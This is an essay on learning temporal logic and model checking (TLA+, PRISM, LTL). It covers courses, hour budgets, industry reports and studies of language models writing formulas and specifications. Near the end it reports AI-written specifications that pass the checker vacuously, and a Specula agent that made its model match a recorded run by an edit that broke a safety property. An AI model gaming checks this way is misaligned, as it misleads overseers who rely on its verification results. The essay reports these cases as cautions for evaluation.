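Some universities taught the subject on campus in 2026. TU Graz's *Verification and Model Checking* had lectures on LTL, CTL, software and probabilistic models, with programming assignments. The lecturers put the slides and homework from the 2024 edition online. The Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy ran seven two-hour lectures in January and February 2026. None of these courses replaces the three free ones, but the Graz homework is useful extra practice.

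Bultan's *Introduction to Temporal Logic and Model Checking* is a short, free set of class notes that describes a system by formulas about the present and next values of its variables. PRISM and TLA+ use the same idea and the same prime mark for the next value, so the notes make both languages easier to read.

### Courses on TLA+

TLA+ has the best free teaching material for people who want to describe designs. Leslie Lamport, who created the language, wrote its main course, *The TLA+ Video Course*, which has ten lectures. He asks for a basic understanding of programming and says that some elementary university mathematics helps. He warns that viewers will often need to stop a video and think, so the running time is a poor guide to how long the course takes.

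In *Learning TLA+*, Lamport recommends the videos to most beginners. They don't cover PlusCal, a notation that looks more like a program, but a free tutorial in 14 sessions does. *New Videos* announces a crash course of two 90-minute lectures on Paxos, an algorithm that lets several computers agree on a value. The course includes exercises and requires no prior knowledge. People who prefer a classroom can pay for a workshop such as *An Introduction to TLA+*, which is meant for experienced programmers. It runs from 9:30 to 5:30 each day and consists mostly of hands-on projects.

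*An Engaging Undergraduate Intro to Model Checking in Software Engineering Using TLA+* (Läufer, Mertin and Thiruvathukal, 2024) describes a university course whose code and notes are free online. The students have already taken five courses, including one in discrete mathematics, and still begin with a three-week review.

The main example is a microwave oven with a door, a timer and a radiation source. The first requirement is that the oven never radiates with the door open. The model checker finds that a user can press start while the door is open, so the students forbid that. It then finds that a user can open the door while the oven is running, so they make opening the door turn off the radiation. The next requirement is that a running oven eventually stops. This fails even though every state is now safe, because the timer may never tick. The students fix it by adding a weak fairness assumption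 about the timer.

If p "leads to" q, then whenever p is true, q must be true at that moment or later. The paper mentions only a future step. The omission makes no difference for the oven, since radiation cannot be on and off at once, but a learner who takes the paper's explanation literally will misread other formulas.

None of these courses gives practice with until or weak until, which TLA+ lacks.

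### What alignment programmes teach

None of the alignment programmes below advertises a full course in temporal logic. The closest is a conference tutorial, *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which the FMAI lab (2026) at Imperial College London presented at two meetings on multi-agent systems in 2026. A tutorial can introduce the subject but cannot provide weeks of practice.

The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) is a graduate course taught in Toronto and on Zoom until 9 December. One of its 12 weeks (three hours of lectures) covers safety guarantees, including formal verification and runtime monitoring, but the week's description doesn't mention temporal logic. The course is free for students at the institute's partner universities and costs 500 Canadian dollars for others.

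Two programmes let people use such skills in research. Apart Research, with Atlas Computing, advertised a part-time fellowship in 2026 on writing and validating specifications for secure software. Its mentors include Shriram Krishnamurthi, who worked on the studies of LTL misconceptions. The fellowship requires no particular background, takes at least eight hours a week and is unpaid by default. The University of Birmingham offers computer science students an eight-week placement, with a scholarship of up to £5,000, on a team that studies formal specification languages for AI safety. Both are mentored projects, so someone who has never written a formula would have to learn during the project.

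Other programmes cover different subjects. MATS's *Provably safe AI* describes an older stream at MATS, a research training programme, that worked on compact proofs about neural networks. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group on topics such as reward misspecification and threat models. It has no work outside the meetings, so the format doesn't allow enough practice to learn a logic. An alignment researcher will therefore have to learn temporal logic and model checking separately, from the free courses and books.

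### From course credits to hours

European universities measure a course's workload in credits of 25 to 30 hours each. The table shows five courses based on Baier and Katoen's book or on the same subject. Four are at the universities of Namur, Lübeck, Marburg and Dresden, where Baier teaches, and the fifth is *Modeling and Verification*, a course for doctoral students.

| Course | Credits | Total hours | In class | Outside class |
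|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namur | 5 | 5 × 25 to 5 × 30 = 125 to 150 | 45 | 80 to 105 |
| Lübeck | 6 | 6 × 30 = 180 | 60 | 120 |
| *Modeling and Verification* | 7 | 7 × 25 to 7 × 30 = 175 to 210 | not stated | not stated |
| Marburg (2018) | 9 | 9 × 30 = 270 | 90 | 180 |
| Dresden | 12 | 12 × 30 = 360 | 120 | 240 |

Dresden doesn't state its hours in class. The 120 comes from eight weekly class hours over 15 weeks, the conversion that Lübeck and Marburg use. (German universities count a 45-minute class as an hour, so the real time in class is somewhat shorter.)

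The courses differ by a factor of almost three because they cover different amounts of material. Namur teaches chapters 1 to 6 and the chapter on clocks. Dresden adds probabilistic or real-time models and expects students to use current model checkers.

In all three German courses, students work two hours outside class for every hour in it, so someone who only watches the lectures does about a third of the work. The same ratio gives rough totals for courses that state no credits: 135 hours for the course with the microwave oven, which has 45 class hours, and 60 hours for Oxford's 20 lectures if each lasts an hour. Aachen has the same weekly timetable as Marburg, two lectures and an exercise class, so 270 hours is a fair guess there.

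### What engineers report

Reports from industry give much shorter times. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business began using TLA+ in 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the best known of these reports, says that engineers at every level, from beginners to the most senior, learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. Some did it on evenings and weekends without help.

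The individual cases are more informative than the average:

- Rath learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification of parts of DynamoDB, a large database service, in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a fault that could lose data. The shortest run that showed it had 35 steps, and reviews and tests had missed it.
- Zhang spent a couple of weeks on two versions of a specification for a network algorithm, found two subtle faults, and then helped to teach other teams.
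- Munteanu spent two weeks on learning the language and specifying an algorithm with a known fault, which had taken months of testing to surface. The model checker found it in seconds. It also showed that the team's planned repair didn't work.

These people reached the third level of competence, but they had advantages that most learners lack. They were professional programmers who knew the systems they modelled, and each had a problem that made the effort worthwhile. Newcombe and colleagues also write that choosing what a model must include is a special skill that takes thoughtful practice.

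In *TLA+ at AWS*, a later talk from the same company, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) describe a typical engineer who has a hard problem, hears about TLA+, learns it alone in less than a week, writes a model and moves on. They had found more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code. But next to the remark that people can learn it quickly, they wrote "survival bias?" on their slide, since those who gave up left no model to find.

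*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, reports that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it when Amazon extended its use beyond the first teams. This account is less favorable than that of the 2015 paper, which Brooker also co-wrote. Teams across the company now also use P, an existing language that Amazon has worked on since 2019, in which engineers describe a system as machines that send each other messages. Brooker and Desai chose it because it is closer to how Amazon's programmers already think.

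Other companies' reports have the same weakness. Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, selected 16 industrial papers from 261. The two main difficulties they report are the steep learning curve and deciding how much detail to put in a model. Seven of the 16 papers cite the Amazon report. Bögli and colleagues acknowledge that companies rarely publish failures, so their sample probably overrepresents successes.

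### A budget of hours for each level

The budget below starts from the pages that the earlier advice on textbooks assigns to each level of competence in Huth and Ryan's *Logic in Computer Science* and in Baier and Katoen. It makes these assumptions:

- A prepared learner, who knows automata, probability and basic logic, covers three pages an hour, with exercises. Namur's course covers 520 pages in 125 to 150 hours, about four an hour, and *Modeling and Verification* covers 594 pages in 175 to 210 hours, about three.
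- An unprepared learner covers two pages an hour.
- Thirty questions in the LTL Tutor take 2.5 hours. Students in one study of LTL needed about five minutes a question.
- At the second level, the learner writes 30 formulas and tests each on a few traces and in Spot, at 20 minutes a formula. This adds ten hours.
- At the third level, the learner models one system of their own in 40 hours. That is half of the two weeks that Munteanu needed, which included learning the language.
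- Four parts of the PRISM tutorial take three hours each.

An unprepared learner also needs to study propositional logic, automata and probability first. Huth and Ryan's introduction to propositional logic has 44 pages, which I count as 22 hours. I allow 80 hours for automata, about half of a six-credit course, and 50 hours for probability, about two credits. Both learners already know some programming.

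| Level | Prepared learner | Hours | Unprepared learner | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading formulas | 79 ÷ 3 + 2.5 | 29 | 22 + 79 ÷ 2 + 2.5 | 64 |
| Writing formulas | 88 ÷ 3 + 10 | 39 | 88 ÷ 2 + 10 | 54 |
| Modelling and checking | 215 ÷ 3 + 40 | 112 | 80 + 215 ÷ 2 + 40 | 228 |
| The same with probabilities | 86 ÷ 3 + 12 | 41 | 50 + 86 ÷ 2 + 12 | 105 |
| Total | | 221 | | 451 |

At eight hours a week, the minimum for the Apart fellowship, a prepared learner can write formulas after about nine weeks and check probabilistic models after a little over six months. An unprepared learner needs 15 weeks to reach the first stage and a little over a year to reach the second.

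Someone who only wants to write rules for tool-using agents can skip Baier and Katoen in the first two levels. This removes 124 pages and cuts a prepared learner's time from 68 hours to about 27, but it also leaves out a proper account of safety and liveness. Someone who wants only probabilities can start with Oxford's slides, which introduce probability as they go, and may not need the separate 50 hours.

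Missing background matters most at the third level. Reading and writing formulas requires logic but no automata or probability, so the unprepared learner is only about 50 hours behind after two levels. After the third, the gap is 230 hours, more than half of it preliminary study.

The time needed for the fourth level, extending the methods, can't be estimated from page counts. The two books have 325 pages on it, or 108 hours for a prepared learner, but reading about reductions and proofs is different from finding one. A master's thesis in Europe, usually 30 credits or 750 to 900 hours, is about the smallest project in which someone develops a method of their own. Adding the earlier levels brings the total to about 1,100 to 1,200 hours. This is a minimum, because someone who wrote a thesis under close supervision may not be able to do the next one alone.

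### How well does the budget hold up?

The total depends most on reading speed. The prepared learner's estimate of 221 hours falls to about 180 at four pages an hour and rises to about 300 at two. The 40 hours for a first model are also uncertain, because a model with four states takes an afternoon, while a model of a real agent may take months.

Courses not used to calculate the budget provide a rough check on it. Lübeck plans 180 hours for a course on the same book, and the budget allows 180 for the first three levels without probabilities. Marburg plans 270 for a course with a similar title. Dresden plans 360 for one that also covers probabilistic or real-time models, compared with 221 in the budget. The budget is at the low end of what universities plan, partly because it leaves out exams and long parts of the book, but learners may need 50% more time than it allows.

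The two to three weeks of full-time work reported from Amazon come to 80 to 120 hours, compared with our budget of 180 hours for a prepared learner. But Amazon's engineers did not study automata or the algorithms inside a model checker. If we remove the 124 pages on those subjects, and also leave out Baier and Katoen for the first two levels, the budget falls to just under 100 hours, which agrees with the Amazon reports. The reports of under a week remain outside the range, and their speakers suspected survivorship bias.

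That bias can be large. Suppose 100 engineers start to learn TLA+, 20 succeed within two weeks and 80 give up. A paper that describes only the 20 would read the same if nobody had given up. Readers can learn from Amazon's accounts how long successful learners took, but not how likely a newcomer is to succeed.

A more serious problem is that course hours don't measure skill. The students who got nearly half of their LTL formulas wrong had taken a course, and researchers who already knew LTL still got more than a quarter wrong. Credits are also based on the workload a university plans for an average student, and the course pages don't report how long students actually worked.

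Student surveys don't supply the missing evidence. Nineteen students answered 15 questions about formal methods before and after the TLA+ course with the microwave oven. Their average score rose from 3.0 to 4.1, and 84% reported a positive experience. Läufer and colleagues present this mainly as greater receptiveness to formal methods, but nobody tested whether these students could find a fault in a model they hadn't seen before.

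The time estimate is therefore least reliable for the second level. Thirty practice formulas may be enough for one person, but another may repeat the same misconception in all of them. Instead of counting hours, a learner can take ten English requirements that come with correct formulas written by someone else, write their own formulas, and compare the two with Spot. This test takes an afternoon and is better evidence of competence than a certificate. Someone who gets 28% of formulas wrong, like the researchers, would get all ten right only about 4% of the time (0.72¹⁰). Someone who gets 5% wrong would pass about 60% of the time, so a good writer may fail and have to try again with ten new requirements.

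A similar test for the third level is to model a system from a written description in which someone else has hidden a fault. The learner passes by finding the fault and noticing any requirement that holds only because the model cannot do anything.

### What data would settle it

A useful study would register learners when they start and count all of them, including those who drop out. It would log their hours, test them on the same tasks at each level, and test them again a few months later. Without the later test, we would not know whether a researcher who uses LTL twice a year has to relearn it each time.

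The learners would also need to have the right background. Most of the evidence on learning time comes from computer science students and distributed-systems engineers, while an alignment researcher may know a lot of probability and machine learning but no automata theory. The budget's estimate for such a researcher is a mixture of its two columns, which is a guess.

A study comparing two courses would have to assign learners to them at random. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other passed a test after 70 hours, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few courses in this subject are that large, so several universities would have to take part.

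Some of the data would be easy to collect. Aachen already gives its students online tests during the semester, and could add a question about the hours spent that week to connect time with results. The LTL Tutor stores each learner's answers and could add a short writing test at the start and after every 20 questions. Companies could report how many employees began a course in TLA+ or P and how many models they ended up with.

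## Is it worth learning this now that language models can write formulas?

It is still worth learning to read formulas and to understand what a model checker's result covers, but there is less reason than before to spend a long time practising writing formulas from scratch. A prepared learner needs roughly 70 hours to learn to read and write formulas, while a language model can draft a formula or a whole TLA+ model within seconds. In published tests these drafts were often wrong, but systems that let the language model run a checker and repair its draft did much better.

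### How well do models turn English into LTL?

The broadest recent test, *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, April 2026), gave seven language models 447 English requirements to translate into LTL, 306 from the 2022 study of LTL misconceptions and 141 from textbooks. The prompt fixed the atomic propositions, and NuSMV checked whether each model's formula was equivalent to the correct one. Averaged over all models and prompts, only about half of the answers were valid LTL and 24% were equivalent to the correct formula.

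That average mostly reflects older models. The newest of the seven was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The others, all from 2023 or 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Gemini 1.5 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Results depended heavily on the prompt. The best prompt had the model build the formula as nested Python objects, with one constructor for each operator, which made clear what each operator applied to. With it, the strongest models got just over 61% right according to the paper's text, but 72% according to its table of best results. The most common remaining error was giving a temporal operator the wrong scope, and models sometimes swapped G and F. People make both mistakes too. Like people, models were better at judging traces than at writing formulas, and they classified about 80% of traces correctly with the Python prompt.

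Danso and colleagues ran a smaller test with Claude 4.5. On 56 requirements from the misconception study, it was right 46% to 54% of the time, depending on the prompt. Students in that study did about as well and researchers did better, though they answered a different selection of questions. On 56 security requirements, such as when a user must log in again, Claude 4.5 scored between 38% and 59%. The 59% is 19 correct answers out of 32. The procedure leaves out answers that NuSMV can't compare with the correct formula, which seems to have removed the other 24. Counting those as wrong would lower the score to 34%.

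Other 2026 papers add little about the best models. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) combines a language model with formal checks and draws on about 219,000 requirements, but the general-purpose models in its comparison, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all from 2024. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) covers only 15 requirements and favours small models such as GPT-5 mini, because engineers would have to query them repeatedly. Published tests of this task seem to stop at models from 2025, so today's best models would probably score higher than any of these figures.

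### How well do they write models for TLA+ and PRISM?

Researchers usually test language models on TLA+ by giving them an English description of a system, then running the answer through the TLA+ parser and the model checker TLC. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), the best result was 8.6% of answers passing the model checker. A larger benchmark, *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), followed in July. Given 100 descriptions, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote valid TLA+ for 87% and passed the model checker on 16%. GPT-5 wrote valid TLA+ for 89% and passed on 4%.

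Many of these failures came from mismatched names. TLC looks up constants and properties by the names in a configuration file. One description was of a barrier, where processes wait until all have arrived. TLC looked for a property called BarrierProperty, but the description never mentions that name. When the prompt supplied the names, Opus 4.5's score rose from 16% to 26%.

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, October 2026) avoided this problem by comparing behaviour instead of names. An answer passed if it allowed exactly the same behaviours as the human-written specification. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 38% of the time and GPT-5 11%, compared with 28% and 9% when graded by names. On the 33 tasks whose descriptions stated every required name, Opus 4.8 got 69% right even when graded by names.

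The rise from 16% for Opus 4.5 to 28% for Opus 4.8 overstates the progress. The July benchmark left out 46 trivial specifications, but at least 11 of the 111 tasks in the October test must come from that group. The same GPT-5 model also more than doubled its score between the two tests.

In all three studies, the language model had to answer without tools. Agents that can use tools do far better. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) describes a system in which coding agents read a program's source code, write a TLA+ model of it and infer the properties it should satisfy. The agents then compare the TLA+ model with recorded runs, repair it, check it with TLC, and reproduce each violation in the real program. With Opus 4.8, a run takes 1.4 to 9.9 hours. Members of the same team had spent months writing such specifications by hand.

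Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, across 48 systems, including MongoDB and a library that ships with the GCC compiler. The team reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68. This work requires the third level of competence, modelling and checking a system, on programs much larger than any in a textbook. *PAT-Agent* (2025), a smaller system, also repairs its models using a checker's feedback, and it did better on 40 tasks than language models answering directly.

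There is much less evidence for PRISM. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to turn three plans, for a holiday, a recipe and a wedding, into PRISM, and a small fine-tuned model to turn 36 rules into LTL. They report 97% accuracy for the plans and 83% for the rules. Both figures measure how closely the text resembles a version written by the researchers, and similar text can have a different meaning. For example, `(!d) U a` and `(!d) W a` differ in one character out of eight, so they are 88% similar, but if `a` never happens, only the second accepts an agent that never deletes anything. The plan score also covered only whether the right steps appeared in the right order, not whether the model chose sensible probabilities, which is the hard part of estimating an agent's risks.

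GPT-4 is also an old language model. In one study covered by the review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), the models GPT-4 wrote for a model checker never compiled on the first attempt, and the researchers had to correct them by hand.

### The PICK study: judging traces instead of formulas

If a language model offers a formula, someone has to decide whether it is the right one. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built PICK, a tool that lets people decide without reading the formula (*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, 2026). The user describes a rule in English, and a language model proposes several candidates, usually about four. PICK computes traces on which the candidates differ, shows them in pairs, and asks the user to accept or reject each trace or answer "unsure".

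If the user accepts a trace, every candidate formula that is true of it gets a vote for, and every other candidate gets a vote against. If the user rejects a trace, the candidates that are true of it get a vote against and the others get no vote, so no formula can win just because its rivals lost. The tool eliminates a formula after two votes against it, but the current version lowers this threshold if fewer than two traces separate the remaining candidates.

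Suppose the user types "the agent must not delete files without approval" and the model proposes three formulas, with *a* for approval and *d* for deletion:

| Trace | User's answer | ¬d W a | ¬d U a | G(d → a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} {d} ∅ ∅ … | accept | for | for | against |
| ∅ ∅ ∅ … | accept | for | against | for |
| ∅ {a} {d} ∅ ∅ … | accept | for | for | against |

The third formula now has two votes against it and is eliminated. The other two, ¬d U a and ¬d W a, differ only on the trace where nothing ever happens. The user has already accepted that trace, which ¬d U a rules out. That leaves ¬d W a, and the user didn't need to know the difference between U and W to choose it.

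Prasad and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of formal language. For regular expressions (which describe patterns in text) and access-control policies, they compared two groups that judged examples with a control group that chose directly from the list of candidates. Each group had 50 people. On one regular-expression problem, 60% and 72% of the two groups that judged examples chose correctly, against 22% of the control group. On another, where none of the candidates was right, 66% and 70% of those who judged examples noticed, against 26% of the control group. The gains on the other two regular-expression problems were smaller and mostly not significant. On the policy problems, 60% to 70% of those who judged examples were right, against 40% to 46% of the control group, and the difference was significant on two of the three problems. Showing the candidate formulas next to the examples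 made no clear difference.

The LTL part had no control group of its own. The 50 participants were crowdworkers who had programming experience and knew Boolean logic, but nobody assumed that they knew LTL. After a short tutorial they judged traces of coloured lights for three requirements:

- Red is on in exactly one state (nine candidates).
- Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off (seven candidates).
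- Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later (three candidates).

Crowdworkers reached the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts, or 56%. In the studies published in 2022 and 2024, people trained in LTL wrote correct formulas for the same requirements in 43% and 44% of cases. The successful crowdworkers judged a median of 14, 16 and 8 traces on the three problems.

This is a good result for the method, but it doesn't fairly compare novices with experts. The trained people had to write a formula from scratch, whereas the crowdworkers had to recognise the right behaviour, and the correct formula was always among the candidates. A fairer control group would have chosen from the same list, as in the other two parts of the study. The groups also answered in different years and under different conditions.

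The crowdworkers differed significantly from the trained groups only on the first problem. The problems also seem to have been harder than average for people writing formulas by hand, since every group in the 2022 study got more than half of its formulas right overall. With only three problems, the results depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

The candidates were formulas that people had written in the earlier studies. Prasad and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing could plausibly make the same mistakes. But they didn't test LTL candidates from a real model, where every candidate might contain the same error, and every LTL problem they used had at least one correct candidate. The crowdworkers also failed in 44% of attempts, far too often for a safety rule that nobody else will check.

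### Is it enough to judge examples?

The PICK study supports the view that researchers now only need to judge examples. A model writes the formulas, software finds traces that satisfy some of them but not others, and the researcher says which behaviour is acceptable. This would replace writing formulas (the second level of competence) and most of reading them (the first level) with judging single traces. People in the misconception studies made the fewest mistakes on that task.

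Prasad and colleagues expect this kind of checking to become more useful as language models improve, because part of the difficulty is that the English is ambiguous. For example, "No deletion without approval" doesn't specify whether one approval covers two deletions, so even a perfect translator would have to ask.

The opposing view is that someone who can't read formulas won't notice a requirement missing from every candidate. The worked example has this problem. The final formula, ¬d W a, allows a second deletion without a new approval, and the user never saw a trace with two deletions. If the model had also proposed a formula that requires an approval for each deletion, every trace accepted by only ¬d W a would have contained a second, unapproved deletion, and the tool could have shown the user one. PICK lets users add their own examples, but they have to think of them first.

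Reading formulas gives only partial protection, though, as the capture-the-flag study by Siu, Leahy and Mann suggested. Knowing which cases people tend to forget may help more, such as a wait that never ends, an event that happens twice, or a session that stops one step early. Learners meet these cases when they study the operators, and can then ask about them in plain English. So I would still recommend the first level, more for these questions than for the notation.

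Traces can't reveal a badly chosen atomic proposition either, because every candidate formula uses the same propositions. For example, no separating trace would show that one customer's approval also unlocks another customer's refund. Defining propositions belongs to the second level, and it is difficult for models too. When Claude 4.5 had to choose its own propositions for the security requirements, its score fell by 6 and 19 points with two of the prompts but rose by 7 with the third. This small test does not settle how much the choice matters.

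The argument for human understanding is strongest at the third level, which is working out what a check has shown. In *TLA+-Bench*, three leading models produced 30 specifications that passed the model checker. Nine of these never left their initial state, and another nine checked only that the variables had values of the right type, which rules out no bad behaviour. A sanity check, such as confirming that the file-deleting agent can still delete files, catches the first problem.

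Agents also cheat in ways that are hard to see. One of Specula's agents was modelling servers that keep copies of a shared log, and its model didn't match a recorded run. The agent made it match by having a server always overwrite the end of its log, but then a delayed message could erase entries that the servers had already agreed on. Specula caught this by also checking the model against a safety property.

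Cheng and colleagues call human review of such models expensive and unreliable, and rely instead on automatic checks that limit one another. This works well for finding bugs because Specula reproduces each one in the real program, so a faulty model mostly wastes time. The checks give weaker support to a claim that no bug exists, because there is no failure to reproduce. An alignment researcher who wants to find faults in an agent can therefore delegate much of the third level, but has to understand the model behind any claim to others that the agent *can't* delete files without approval.

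Somebody also has to decide what counts as correct. MongoDB can be set to report data as committed before it is safely on disk, which breaks a textbook rule. Specula's agents recognised this as a deliberate choice because the project's revision history records it. There may be no such record of what a new AI agent should do.

None of these studies tests the fourth level, extending the methods to new kinds of problem.

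### Does AI help people learn, or only help them finish?

The PICK study measured whether people reached the right formula with the tool. It did not test them afterwards without it, so it doesn't show whether they learned any LTL. They might have, because research in cognitive science, which Prasad and colleagues used in designing the tool, suggests that people notice features more easily when they see contrasting examples side by side.

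But PICK may leave misconceptions uncorrected. Someone who thinks U can hold even if the awaited event never happens can still accept and reject traces correctly, because they are judging the behaviour they want. They get the right formula but may misread U later. The LTL Tutor uses learners' wrong answers to work out what they have misunderstood. A learner who lets a model write every formula gets no such feedback.

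Learners can use a language model and still get practice by writing a formula first, then asking the model for three or four versions. For any version that isn't equivalent to the learner's formula, Spot can find a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. The learner decides whether that trace should pass before looking at the model's formulas. Each disagreement reveals either a mistake in a formula or an ambiguity in the English. This takes only a few minutes per formula, though nobody has tested how much it teaches.

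Learners should be more careful about asking a model to explain why a formula is true or false of a trace. The models in the April evaluation misjudged about one trace in five even with the best prompt. Newer models are probably better, but Spot and the LTL Tutor are free and compute the answer exactly.
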